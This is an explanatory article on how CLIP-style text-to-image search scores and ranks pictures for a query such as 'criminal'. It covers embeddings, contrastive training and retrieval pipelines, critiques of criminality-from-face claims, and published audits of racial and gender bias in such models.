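# Explaining why a model returns particular images for a text query such as "criminal"

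## What happens between typing a word and seeing the images?

In text-to-image search, a person types a word or phrase, a model scores the pictures in a collection by how well each one matches, and the highest-scoring pictures appear on the screen. Search engines long relied mainly on the text around a picture, such as its caption or file name. Many newer systems compare the query with the picture itself, using models that learned from captioned images on the web. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). The name also refers to other models built like it, including open copies.

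"Criminal" names a legal status, so its results are harder to check than those for "red bicycle". A photograph can show an arrest or a prison yard, but nobody can see a conviction in a face. The model still scores every picture and ranks them by score, so explaining why a particular face came up for "criminal" means explaining how it got its score. The ranking depends on associations, which are learned tendencies for a word to score higher with images that have a certain feature. Auditors have found that some of these associations follow perceived race and gender (labels that annotators or classifiers give from appearance).

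People use this kind of search on social platforms, in medicine and in police work. *MMIntentFlow* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, that takes a picture plus a typed request and searches about ten billion entries. *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval* (2026) applies text queries to X-rays, and *Exploring CLIP for Real World, Text-based Image Retrieval* (Sultan, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) tests CLIP on hotel rooms, with sex-trafficking investigations in mind. The US company Flock Safety sells police a video search tool, and "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" is a sample query on its product page, *Flock FreeForm*. Officers have used the tool to look for people at least hundreds of times, sometimes naming the person's race, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* (July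 2026). A newer Flock product, still in testing in August 2026, can search an area on a map for people who fit a physical description. In Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer worries that officers will type "Find me criminal patterns" into it. The United States has no consistent national rules for such tools, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (July 2026). Flock's product page credits "powerful AI" without naming a model, so findings about CLIP are at best a hypothesis about what Flock's customers see.

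### From the query to a score

A computer can't directly compare the letters in a query such as "a photo of a criminal" with the pixels in an image, so CLIP turns both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same length. CLIP is a dual encoder, meaning that it has one network for text and one for images, and that the resulting embeddings can be compared directly.

On the text side, the software converts the phrase to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. Common words usually stay whole. The software adds one marker at the start and another at the end. The sequence then passes through a transformer, a layered network in which each position gathers information from other positions. The smallest text encoder that Radford and colleagues used has 12 layers and 63 million adjustable numbers. In this encoder, each position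 can draw only on the positions before it, so only the end marker can gather information from the whole phrase. CLIP multiplies the end marker's numbers in the top layer by a learned matrix. The product is the query's embedding, which has several hundred numbers in CLIP and 2,048 in some newer models.

Radford and colleagues noticed that captions on the web rarely consist of a single word, and that a word on its own can be ambiguous. "Crane", for example, may mean a bird or a machine. Putting each label in the template "A photo of a ..." raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, by 1.3%. The template changes the embedding, so it can change the ranking.

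The image encoder has normally done its work long before anyone types. In the transformer version of CLIP, it cuts each picture into small square patches, adds one extra position to collect a summary, and runs the sequence through its own layers. A second learned matrix turns the summary into an embedding of the same length as the text embedding, and the search service stores it. In the notation of *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024), with $e_v$ for the image embedding and $e_t$ for the text embedding, the score is

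$$\text{score}(v,t)=\frac{e_v}{\lVert e_v\rVert}\cdot\frac{e_t}{\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

This is cosine similarity, which is computed by scaling both lists to length one, multiplying them position by position, and adding up the products. The result is between −1 and 1.

An invented example with four numbers per embedding shows the arithmetic. Suppose the query's embedding is (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and the collection holds three pictures. All four embeddings already have length one, give or take rounding, so the only steps left are multiplying and adding.

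| Invented image | Embedding | Products with the query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a woman being arrested | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.56 + 0 + 0 + 0.06 | 0.62 |
| B: a plain portrait of a man | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0 | 0.70 |
| C: a woman in a garden | (0, 0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 + 0 + 0.14 + 0.096 | 0.24 |

The portrait ranks above the arrest, although the arrest is the only one of the three pictures that has anything to do with the law. Nothing in the calculation identifies this as a mistake. The four axes are unlabeled, as they are in a real embedding, so we can see only that the portrait's score came from the second and third axes, and the arrest's came from the first, with a little from the fourth.

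### How training sets the numbers

The numbers come from contrastive training, which teaches a model to tell matching pairs of images and captions from mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million such pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 terms, keeping up to 20,000 pairs per term. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, a threshold "criminal" would easily meet.

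Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. The model embeds every image and every caption in the batch and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. That gives 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones. An optimiser then adjusts both encoders a little so that the correct pairings score higher and the wrong ones lower. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, $N$ for the batch size, and $\tau$ for a small positive number called the temperature. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

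$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of the true caption for one image, computed from the image's scores against all the captions. The second is the probability of the true image for one caption, computed from the caption's scores against all the images. The loss would be zero if all these probabilities were one, and it grows as they fall.

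The temperature controls how strongly a difference in score affects the odds. The model learns it during training along with its other parameters, and Radford and colleagues capped it so that scores are multiplied by at most 100. At that cap, the gap of 0.08 between the invented portrait and the invented arrest becomes odds of roughly 3,000 to 1 in favour of the portrait. The temperature doesn't change the order of the pictures, so a search that only ranks them can ignore it.

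In *Modest-Align*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how strongly each training step adjusts the score of an image-caption pair. Training raises a true pair's score in proportion to how far the model's probability for that pair falls short of 1, and lowers a wrong pair's score in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Most of the correction therefore goes to pairings the model currently confuses. They also object that the loss treats every caption as a perfect match for its image, however loosely the two fit.

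The training loss contains no definition of "criminal" and no check on whether a caption is true. If someone on the web captioned a plain portrait "criminal", that pair counts as much as a photo of a dog captioned "dog". Any visible feature that helps separate pictures captioned "criminal" from the rest of the batch lowers the loss, whether it is handcuffs, a grey backdrop or a type of face. This kind of training therefore cannot distinguish features that bear on crime from those that merely tend to appear alongside the word.

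The training loss compares texts with images, but never texts with other texts or images with other images (*Cross the Gap*, 2025). Two pictures can score equally well for "criminal" while their embeddings lie far apart, so appearing together in the results doesn't prove that they matched the query for the same reason.

### What real scores look like

The scores in the invented example are much too high for CLIP. Liu and colleagues used the model to score about 3.5 million matched image-caption pairs from four widely used datasets. About 97% of the scores fell between 0.20 and 0.40, and none reached 0.50. The average was about 0.30 for COCO, whose captions were carefully written, and about 0.29 for two datasets with captions taken from the web.

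Part of the reason is probably the modality gap. Contrastive training tends to leave text embeddings in one region of the space and image embeddings in another, so even a well-matched text and image are some distance apart. *Cross the Gap* adds that a lower temperature widens the gap.

A score of 0.30 for "a photo of a criminal" is meaningful only in comparison with other images' scores for the same query. It is not a 30% chance that the person is a criminal, or a probability of anything else. Those scores fall within a narrow range, which suggests that small differences often decide who appears on the first page. The figures from Liu and colleagues come from captions that each have a matching image. A typed query has no such image, so its best score depends on which images the collection contains.

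### Finding the top of the list

With a few thousand images, a computer can score every one, sort them and show the user the k highest-scoring images (the top-k), where k might be 20 or 50. Engineers call this a nearest-neighbour search because the images with the highest scores are also the closest to the query. For embeddings with a vector length of one, the squared distance between two embeddings is $2-2s$, where $s$ is their cosine similarity, so distance falls as similarity rises.

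Comparing the query with every embedding becomes too slow in a collection of millions or billions, so large services use approximate search. One common method links each embedding to some of its neighbours in advance, then follows those links towards the query. Another groups the embeddings into clusters, stores them in compressed form, and searches only the clusters closest to the query. Both methods sometimes miss a picture that belongs in the top-k.

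Ramanatha, Singh and Ramanath (2026), in *Fidelity Synopses*, measured how often a search index leaves out images that the model scored among the best. They indexed 5.8 million captioned web images under three current embedding models (SigLIP 2, Qwen3-VL and Jina-v4) and an open copy of CLIP, and tried nine index settings on each. For most text queries, a setting that needed little compute recovered at least 70% of the top-k images by the model's own scores. None of the nine settings did so for a small share of queries: 0.1% under the CLIP copy, 1.0% under SigLIP 2, 1.4% under Qwen3-VL and 4.7% under Jina-v4. The modality gap contributes here too, because an index built around image embeddings can work poorly for a text query that lies far from all of them.

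The newer models work the same way, except that they use a single network for both text and images. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, for example, is based on a language model that also accepts images. It still embeds the query and each picture separately and then compares the embeddings.

### Is there a reasoning path?

In a dual encoder, the image encoder computes each picture's embedding without access to any query, perhaps months before the search. When someone types a query, the text encoder computes its embedding without access to any picture. The system then takes the dot product of the query's embedding with each picture's embedding and sorts the pictures by the result. People who get a disturbing result often ask for the model's reasoning, but this process includes no chain of inferences such as "this man looks dangerous, dangerous men commit crimes, so he matches."

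This does not make the encoders simple. Each one has many layers, and researchers can study what happens inside them. But the layers of the text encoder work on the phrase alone and those of the image encoder on the picture alone, so no layer in either one relates this man to this word. An honest account of the "path" has to describe two separate computations and explain why their results point in similar directions. (Some other models do write out reasons for choosing an image, and whether those reasons describe the choice is a question of its own.)

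### What else a search service may do

Deployed services seldom rank images by the dot product alone. Many also match the query against captions or other nearby text, and for some collections this works far better than matching against pixels. Zafeiriou, Koulouris and Maglogiannis (2026) tested both in *Structure-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Under Data Scarcity, Privacy Constraints and Out-of-Domain Content*, using 10,421 figures from reference books on forensic pathology, dentistry and geology. A person graded the first five results for each query without knowing which method had found them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, caption search scored 0.85, 0.87 and 0.76 in the three fields. The best of the models that compared text with pixels, which included CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.27. Even BM25, a decades-old formula that counts matching keywords,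 beat every method that ignored the captions. Wound photographs and rock sections differ greatly from ordinary web pictures, so the gap may well be smaller for portraits. Where a service searches captions, a man's picture can come up for "criminal" simply because somebody wrote the word beside it.

The stored embedding can also include information from text. The chest X-ray system averages the embedding of each image with that of its written report and searches the averages, so a high score there may come more from the report than from the X-ray.

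A reranker, a second and slower model, may then reorder the first results. The one at Xiaohongshu processes the query and each candidate image together, so the query and images are processed separately only in the first pass. A reranker can move an image from fortieth place to first, but it cannot recover one that the first pass missed, so Zhao and colleagues rebuilt both stages together.

Earlier users' clicks can also affect which images later users see, even if the encoder stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tested their system on live users and reported, among other gains, a 28% relative rise in the rate at which people clicked on one of the first four results. Services can also feed clicks directly into the ranking.

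Filters may block a query or remove some of the results, but they do not always work as their owners describe. Flock denies that anyone can search its system by race, according to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (July 2026), yet the searches 404 Media reviewed include one for a "white woman wearing grey shirt".

### Four questions in "why this image?"

The question "Why did this image come up?" can therefore be about several things. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three of them, and a search system adds a fourth. The paper's general term is attribution, which means dividing a model's output among the things that may have produced it.

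Researchers can explain the score of 0.70 by studying the input, the model's internal parts or the training data. For the input, they ask which parts of the portrait and which words of the query raised the score. A simple test is to cover part of the picture with a grey square and compute the score again. For the internal parts, they can switch off some layers or attention heads (the parallel units in a layer that move information between positions) and see whether the score falls. For the training data, they ask which captioned images brought such portraits close to the word. They could test this directly by leaving out some examples and training the model again, but that is hardly practical with 400 million pairs, so they mostly estimate the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods for these three questions have more in common than their separate literatures suggest, since they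 all remove or alter something, measure the output's sensitivity to small changes, or fit a simple model to a complicated one.

The remaining question is which stages of the search system determined the result: whether the portrait was returned because of its embedding, a caption or the reranker, and whether the index or the filter dropped a picture that matched better. It is sensible to settle this early, because if an editor's caption put the portrait at the top, studying CLIP's attention heads will not explain why it ranked there.

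The answers can all be true at once. For example, a grey backdrop might have raised the portrait's score, a few attention heads might have carried that information, and the backdrop might have mattered because police photographs in the training data had it. But it is a mistake to treat an answer to one question as an answer to another, such as by taking a highlighted face as proof of what the training data contained.

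### When is an explanation faithful?

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the model reached the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Explaining the invented portrait by saying "The man looks threatening" has the same weakness, because it sounds like a reason but nothing in the computation supports it.

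The products in the table, by contrast, are a completely faithful account of the score, with 0.30 from the second axis and 0.40 from the third. But they are of little use until somebody finds out what those axes respond to. Much of the research on CLIP tries to translate the numbers into terms that people understand, and any translation can lose or distort something.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by judging it sensible, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. They also conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

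## Which images come back for "criminal", and is there a right answer?

A picture of an arrest, a prison cell or a cartoon burglar with a sack over his shoulder is a reasonable result for "criminal", because it shows something people connect with crime. An ordinary portrait is not, because a face doesn't show whether someone has been convicted.

### Words that pictures illustrate badly

Imageability is psychologists' term for how easily a word brings a picture to mind. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to ImageNet, whose makers had entered nouns into image search engines and paid workers to confirm the results. Twelve graduate students first flagged 1,593 of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people because the labels were offensive or could cause offence if applied wrongly. The students' instructions gave "thief" as an example of a label people would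 not like to receive, and "criminal" would surely count as another.

Online workers then rated the remaining 1,239 labels from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" averaged 4.86, "job candidate" 2.64 and "hobbyist" 1.20. Only 158 labels averaged 4 or higher, and Yang and colleagues advise against training recognition models on the rest.

"Criminal" might have scored high on this scale, since most people can quickly picture a masked burglar. But a word can be easy to picture even if people can't tell by sight whom it applies to. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but kept the older definition because psychologists had well-tested ways to measure it.

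They also explain that search engines favour the most distinctive images, so even a word with no particular look returns pictures that look alike. It isn't always possible to tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, so a search for the word brings up people in traditional Bahamian costume. A search for "beekeeper" brings up people with bees, although beekeepers aren't always with their bees. For "criminal", the equivalents are presumably handcuffs, masks and mugshots.

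A model can learn such pictures well. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories, and it was right 63.8% of the time for easily pictured labels and 53.0% for the others. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was only 0.23. The classifier reached 89% on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times), although that label's imageability was only 2.5. Many of its pictures showed ancient artefacts, some with no person in them. So if a model returns similar faces for "criminal" every time, that is not evidence that criminals look alike.

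### Can a face give it away?

Some researchers have claimed that a classifier can identify criminals from their faces. Wu and Zhang trained classifiers on identity photographs of 730 people they counted as criminals and 1,126 they did not, and reported an accuracy of 89.5%. Hashemi and Hall later reported 97% on another collection. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argue in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that the task is impossible and that both results have a more mundane explanation.

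Their argument starts with five photographs of one person, taken before the person ever thought of committing a crime, after the decision to commit one, after the act, in prison and after release. Anyone who wants an algorithm to label only some of them "criminal" has to believe that an intention, an act, a verdict or a release changes a face, while anyone who wants it to label all five has to believe that people are born criminal and that it shows. The law also varies with place and time. Marijuana use broke US federal law while many states allowed it, so the same face could belong in both the "criminal" and "noncriminal" categories.

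Bowyer and colleagues attribute the high accuracies to where the pictures came from. Hashemi and Hall took every "criminal" face from a government set of scanned, printed mugshots, and every "non-criminal" face from five collections of photographs of live people. The file formats also differed. To show how easily a classifier can use these differences, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple one to separate the same kind of mugshots from ordinary web photographs of faces. It was right 95.9% of the time. They then gave it faces from a third collection, in which few people, if any, were likely to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of the faces criminal.

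To rule out a spurious result, Wu and Zhang gave the faces random labels and trained the classifiers again. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) reports that accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the original classifiers had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it can't show that the difference was in the faces. Random labels mix the police-supplied photographs with those from the web, so a classifier that had learned only where each picture came from would also have done no better than guessing.

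A mugshot doesn't necessarily show a criminal either. US police take mugshots when they book people after an arrest, and some of those people have done nothing wrong. Bowyer and colleagues note that mugshots of civil rights leaders who broke unjust laws are easy to find online.

People tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy or threatening, and psychologists can predict these impressions quite well. Bowyer and colleagues stress that agreement about an impression does not make it true. This matters for image search because CLIP had only unchecked captions to learn from, so it may well have picked up what people think a criminal looks like, but not who had committed a crime.

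How a picture was made or marked can also affect its score. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) had CLIP choose among the labels "man", "woman", "missing person" and "suspected murderer" for a photograph of a man and a woman. Drawing a circle around either person made the last two labels more likely, although the circle carried no information about that person. The researchers suspect that the training data contained police footage and missing-person notices with people marked this way, but they could not check. Mugshot framing or security-camera grain might similarly raise a portrait's score for "criminal".

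### Should the results show how people use the word?

There is a reasonable case that an image search for "criminal" should return the pictures people publish under that word, stereotypes included, because the person searching may want to see them. A media historian, for example, could hardly study those stereotypes in filtered results. Dictionaries record slurs without endorsing them, and on this view an image search does the same with pictures. The right results would then be the images people caption "criminal", in the same proportions as they are published.

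One reply is that web pictures are a distorted record of usage. Yang and colleagues point out that stock photography brings stereotypes into search results, and cite earlier work in which image searches for occupations exaggerated real gender ratios. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large public training set, reports that crime-related captions are disproportionately associated with Black and Middle Eastern people. CLIP also goes beyond recorded usage by applying the word to pictures that nobody has ever captioned "criminal", including portraits of people with no connection to crime.

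The more serious objection, which would remain even if the record were perfect, is that a page of search results can put a stranger's face under the word "criminal", whereas a dictionary entry doesn't name anyone. The historian needs pictures that somebody did caption that way, ideally with the caption and date attached, not new ones that a model matches to the word.

Other proposed targets fit "criminal" no better. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues) aims for equal representation when a query mentions neither gender nor race. This works for "nurse", because a nurse from any group is a correct result. But if a search for "criminal" returns ten innocent people from each group, all of them are still wrong. Another possible target is the mix of people in the real world. Yang and colleagues leave the choice of target to the users of their dataset,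 who might want equal numbers for one purpose and census proportions for another. "Criminal" has no obvious census to match, because the people who commit offences, the people police arrest and the people courts convict are different populations, and all three vary from country to country.

The only correct matches for "criminal" are pictures that depict crime, policing or punishment, or that come with a reliable record of what their subject did. A collection of ordinary portraits contains none of these, so the correct result would be an empty page. A top-k search always returns the closest images, however poorly they match.

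### The closest test so far

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues ran almost exactly this search in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They compiled 374 words that could cause harm if a model associated them with one group of people. The words cover subjects such as occupations, health, religion and politics, and 28 of them, including "criminal", "felon", "thief" and "terrorist", fall under criminal justice. They put each noun into the template "a photo of a/an ..." and each adjective into "a photo of a/an ... person".

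The audit used the training portion of FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs from Flickr that its makers balanced by perceived race and gender. Paid annotators had assigned each face to one of seven racial groups. Hamidieh and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's original CLIP; OpenCLIP, an open copy trained on about two billion image-text pairs from the web; a version trained on pictures of faces; and one that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. For each word and model, they took the 100 faces with the highest cosine similarity to the word and counted how many came from each group.

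They summarised the results with two measures. The association score compares averages over the whole collection. For a caption $c$, a group of faces $G$, all other faces $\bar G$ and the whole collection $D$, with $s$ for cosine similarity, it is

$$\text{C-ASC}(c,G)=\frac{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s(c,g)-\frac{1}{|\bar G|}\sum_{h\in \bar G}s(c,h)}{\operatorname{std}_{u\in D}\,s(c,u)}$$

The association score is the group's average score for the caption minus everyone else's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The division puts different words on the same scale. For example, if one group averages 0.24, the others average 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the association score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the two averages are equal.

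The second measure, normalised entropy, describes how evenly the top 100 faces are spread over the groups. If $p_i$ is the share of the top 100 that comes from group $i$, and there are $n$ groups, it is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i$$

It equals 1 when every group has the same share and 0 when all the faces come from one group. Suppose that, of 100 faces, 40 come from one of the seven groups and 10 from each of the other six. The large group contributes $-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.367$ and each small group contributes $-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.230$. The total is 1.748, and dividing by $\ln 7\approx 1.946$ gives about 0.90.

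A score of 0.90 sounds close to fair, although one group has four times as many faces as any other. Even a random choice of 100 faces would average about 0.98, because chance rarely produces equal shares. The measure also doesn't show which group is largest, so the score would be 0.90 whether the group with 40 faces was White or Black.

For OpenCLIP, Hamidieh and colleagues report the crime-related word with the highest association score for each of five groups:

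| Perceived group | Word | Association score |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 |
| East Asian | abnormal | 0.40 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 |
| White | psychopath | 0.32 |
| Latino/Hispanic | gang-related | 0.20 |

Every group has a top word, so a group's appearance in this table means little. The size of the score matters more, and the score for "terrorist" stands out. Even a modest score such as 0.37 can noticeably change search results, because a search shows only the top of the ranking, where small differences between groups have a larger effect. Suppose that seven equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, that six of them share the same average, and that a search returns the top one in a thousand faces. If the seventh group had an association score of 0.37, it would supply about 36 of every 100 results, compared with 14 if there were no difference.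 At 1.05, it would supply about 88. Real scores don't fit these assumptions exactly, but Hamidieh and colleagues did get mostly Middle Eastern men when they searched for "terrorist".

Hamidieh and colleagues include "criminal" in their word list but single out other words in their results. Their tables still give an upper limit for its scores, because no word in a category can score higher than the category's top word. In OpenCLIP, the association score of "criminal" is at most 0.37 with Black faces, 0.32 with White faces and 0.20 with Latino faces. For women's faces, the highest score of any crime-related word was 0.02, so women cannot have scored noticeably higher than men for "criminal" on average, and may have scored a good deal lower. The limit is highest for Middle Eastern faces, at 1.05, but their actual score could be lower, so these limits do not settle which group leads the results.

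Another audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), did use the word itself, comparing "A photo of a criminal" with portraits of Black people from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection of standardised photographs. As the training sets of the OpenCLIP models grew, the scores of its example portraits passed 0.28, the minimum that the makers of the training data had set for accepting that a web caption matched its picture. By that standard, "criminal" was an acceptable caption for a plain portrait.

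Hamidieh and colleagues audited four models. Averaged over the categories, OpenCLIP's results were the most even by race but the least even by gender, while the model altered to reduce gender bias had the least even results by race. A finding about one version of CLIP therefore may not hold for another.

Hamidieh and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that, because each picture contains only a face, bias in the model must explain any association. Flickr portraits also differ in lighting, expression, beards, headscarves and picture quality, and any of these could raise a score while being more common in one group than in another. The audit shows who appears in the results, but not which feature caused them to appear. The study also didn't examine how users would interpret the results. A collection that included more than portraits could give quite different results, since pictures of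 handcuffs or police cars might outrank every portrait.

Hamidieh and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a word suits a set of faces. They compare the average score of the word's top results with the same average for each of the 10,000 most common English words. A word at the 75th percentile scores higher than three quarters of those words. A search service could run this check before showing anyone's portrait, though a high percentile would only mean that the model gives the word a relatively high score for those faces, not that the word describes them accurately.

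### When labels compete for a face

OpenAI had tested CLIP with crime words when it released the model. Radford and colleagues reported the test in the original paper, and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) discussed it further. OpenAI gave the model 10,000 FairFace pictures and had it choose one label for each. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, and the others were "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal" and the names of three kinds of ape.

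CLIP put 16.5% of the men's pictures and 9.8% of the women's into one of the three crime categories. By perceived race, the rates were as follows:

| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

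White faces received crime labels most often, which may surprise anyone who expects a search for "criminal" to return mainly Black faces. But the test was not a search. In classification, labels compete for one image. In retrieval, images compete for one query. The same scores can lead to opposite results, as two invented faces show:

| | Score for its own group's label | Score for "criminal" | Classification | Rank in a search for "criminal" |
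|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face P | 0.24 | 0.25 | "criminal" | 2 |
| Face Q | 0.29 | 0.27 | its own group | 1 |

Face P is labeled "criminal" only because its proper label fits it badly. Face Q has a higher score for "criminal", so it comes first in the search, but it isn't labeled "criminal" because another label fits it better.

Something like this may explain the high rate for White faces. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, found that CLIP was comparatively poor at recognising White faces in FairFace as White. If "White man" is a weak label for those pictures, "criminal" can outscore it without scoring especially high. About one in seven Black faces received an animal label and so could not also count as criminal, which may have lowered the rate of crime labels for Black faces. We therefore can't tell from the table which group would come first in a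 search.

Changing the list of labels changed the outcome too. Among people aged 10 to 19, 29.5% received a crime-related or non-human label, but the figure fell to 14.7% when Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list. Adding that label would not affect a search for "criminal", because each face's score for that word would stay the same. One extra label can therefore make a photo-tagging system look much safer in a test without changing a search engine that runs on the same model.

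Classification can also hide associations that a search would expose. Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP label portraits of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations. Among labels with a probability of at least 4%, the most likely for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "prisoner" and "mobster" began to appear for men, and "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women. The top label alone would not show these associations, but a search for "mobster" would rank the same portraits by their score for that word, even if "lawmaker" scored higher.

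### A robot that had to choose

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a robot acts on such a ranking. The researchers gave a robot blocks with photographs of faces on them and used an existing method that relies on CLIP to match a spoken or written command to objects. One command was "pack the criminal block in the brown box".

The experiment in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* is a search over a very small collection of images, in which a robot arm picks up its choices instead of displaying them on a page. In one trial, the robot first picked up the block with a photograph of a man who described himself as Black and put it in the box. Its second choice was a man who described himself as White. The result of one trial could be chance, but over the whole experiment the robot's choices varied with the race of the person pictured.

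On a poster about the work, Hundt objects that the scene contains no image of a criminal, so putting any block in the box amounts to judging character from a face. A robot that packed blocks from every group equally often would still be judging character this way. Hundt and colleagues found that a robot with its emergency stop pressed did better on key tasks than the working one, because it never carried out a harmful command. They conclude that correcting the disparities would not be enough, and recommend pausing, reworking or even winding down methods that behave this way until someone can show they are safe and fair.

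A search engine's equivalent of the emergency stop would be a minimum score, below which it shows nothing. This might remove plainly irrelevant pictures, but it would probably not protect people in portraits, since some portraits already score above 0.28 for "A photo of a criminal", the minimum that dataset makers accepted as a match. A cutoff high enough to exclude those portraits would also exclude many correctly captioned pictures, which average only about 0.29 or 0.30 under CLIP. A rule about the word would be more dependable, such as one that keeps ordinary portraits out of the results for "criminal" whatever they score.

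### Newer models

Recent audits cover more models but mostly address other questions. Sun and colleagues tested CLIP and three other models (ALIGN, BridgeTower and OWLv2) on four sets of photographs, using 15 extra labels such as "criminal" and "hero". They added these to the correct labels and measured how likely each model was to choose them, for instance by labelling a chef a criminal. They report bias in all four models. This is again a test of classification. They also rescaled each model's results separately in their charts, so a darker dot for one model than for another doesn't indicate stronger bias.

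*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tests multilingual models. Its crime test measures which of two insulting descriptions a model ranks higher, such as "photo of a Black man criminal" or "photo of a Black man animal". A search for "criminal" usually names no group and offers no alternative, so the test is a poor guide to what that search would return.

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured associations between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant words in the embeddings, then checked whether retrieval results showed the same associations. The face images came from the Chicago Face Database. The method suits the question well, but the words came from a general list of positive and negative terms, not words about crime.

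Nobody appears to have published a search audit with crime words for SigLIP 2 or Qwen3-VL-Embedding, two newer models that search services can use, so their results for "criminal" could be better or worse than OpenCLIP's. Hamidieh and colleagues' word list, faces and formulas would work for either model.

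## What changes the ranking when the model is left as it is?

The audit by Hamidieh and colleagues did not establish why a search for a crime word returns a particular face. Anyone who can run searches can find part of the answer by changing one thing (the query, the collection, a picture or the search system), searching again and comparing the two rankings. The encoders stay unchanged, and the tester doesn't need to look inside them.

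### The wording of the query

"Criminal", "a photo of a criminal" and "a person convicted of a crime" mean much the same to a reader, but CLIP may rank the same pictures differently for each. The bare word might favour film posters, "a photo of" should lower the rank of cartoon burglars, and "convicted" might bring up courtrooms. These are guesses, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of the three. It takes only minutes to search the same collection with each phrase and count how many of the top 50 pictures the lists share. If a portrait is near the top of all three, its link with crime doesn't depend on one particular wording. If it comes up only for the bare word, an explanation that mentions only the man's face is incomplete, because the wording also affects the ranking.

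It also helps to run a search that leaves crime out. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, scored computer-generated faces with CLIP and found differences even for neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person". Asian women's faces scored significantly higher than those of all other groups, and Black men's significantly lower. A face that fits "person" well has a head start in a search for any kind of person, so they subtracted the neutral score. For a face $v$ and a description $d$, with $s$ for cosine similarity,

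$$\Delta(v,d)=s(v,\text{“a photo of a } d \text{ person”})-s(v,\text{“a photo of a person”})$$

Suppose one face scores 0.25 for "a photo of a criminal" and 0.24 for "a photo of a person", while another scores 0.24 and 0.20. The first face ranks higher for "criminal" because the raw score determines the rank. But changing "person" to "criminal" raises its score by only 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the second face, and these increases measure how much the word itself contributed to each score.

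Another useful check is to rank the same images for the opposite query. Hausladen and colleagues found that CLIP's text embeddings of contrasting words, such as "friendly" and "unfriendly", were about as close together as those of words with similar connotations. A face that ranks high for "dishonest person" may therefore rank high for "honest person" too. A tester should check where a portrait ranks for "a law-abiding person" before concluding that CLIP links it with crime.

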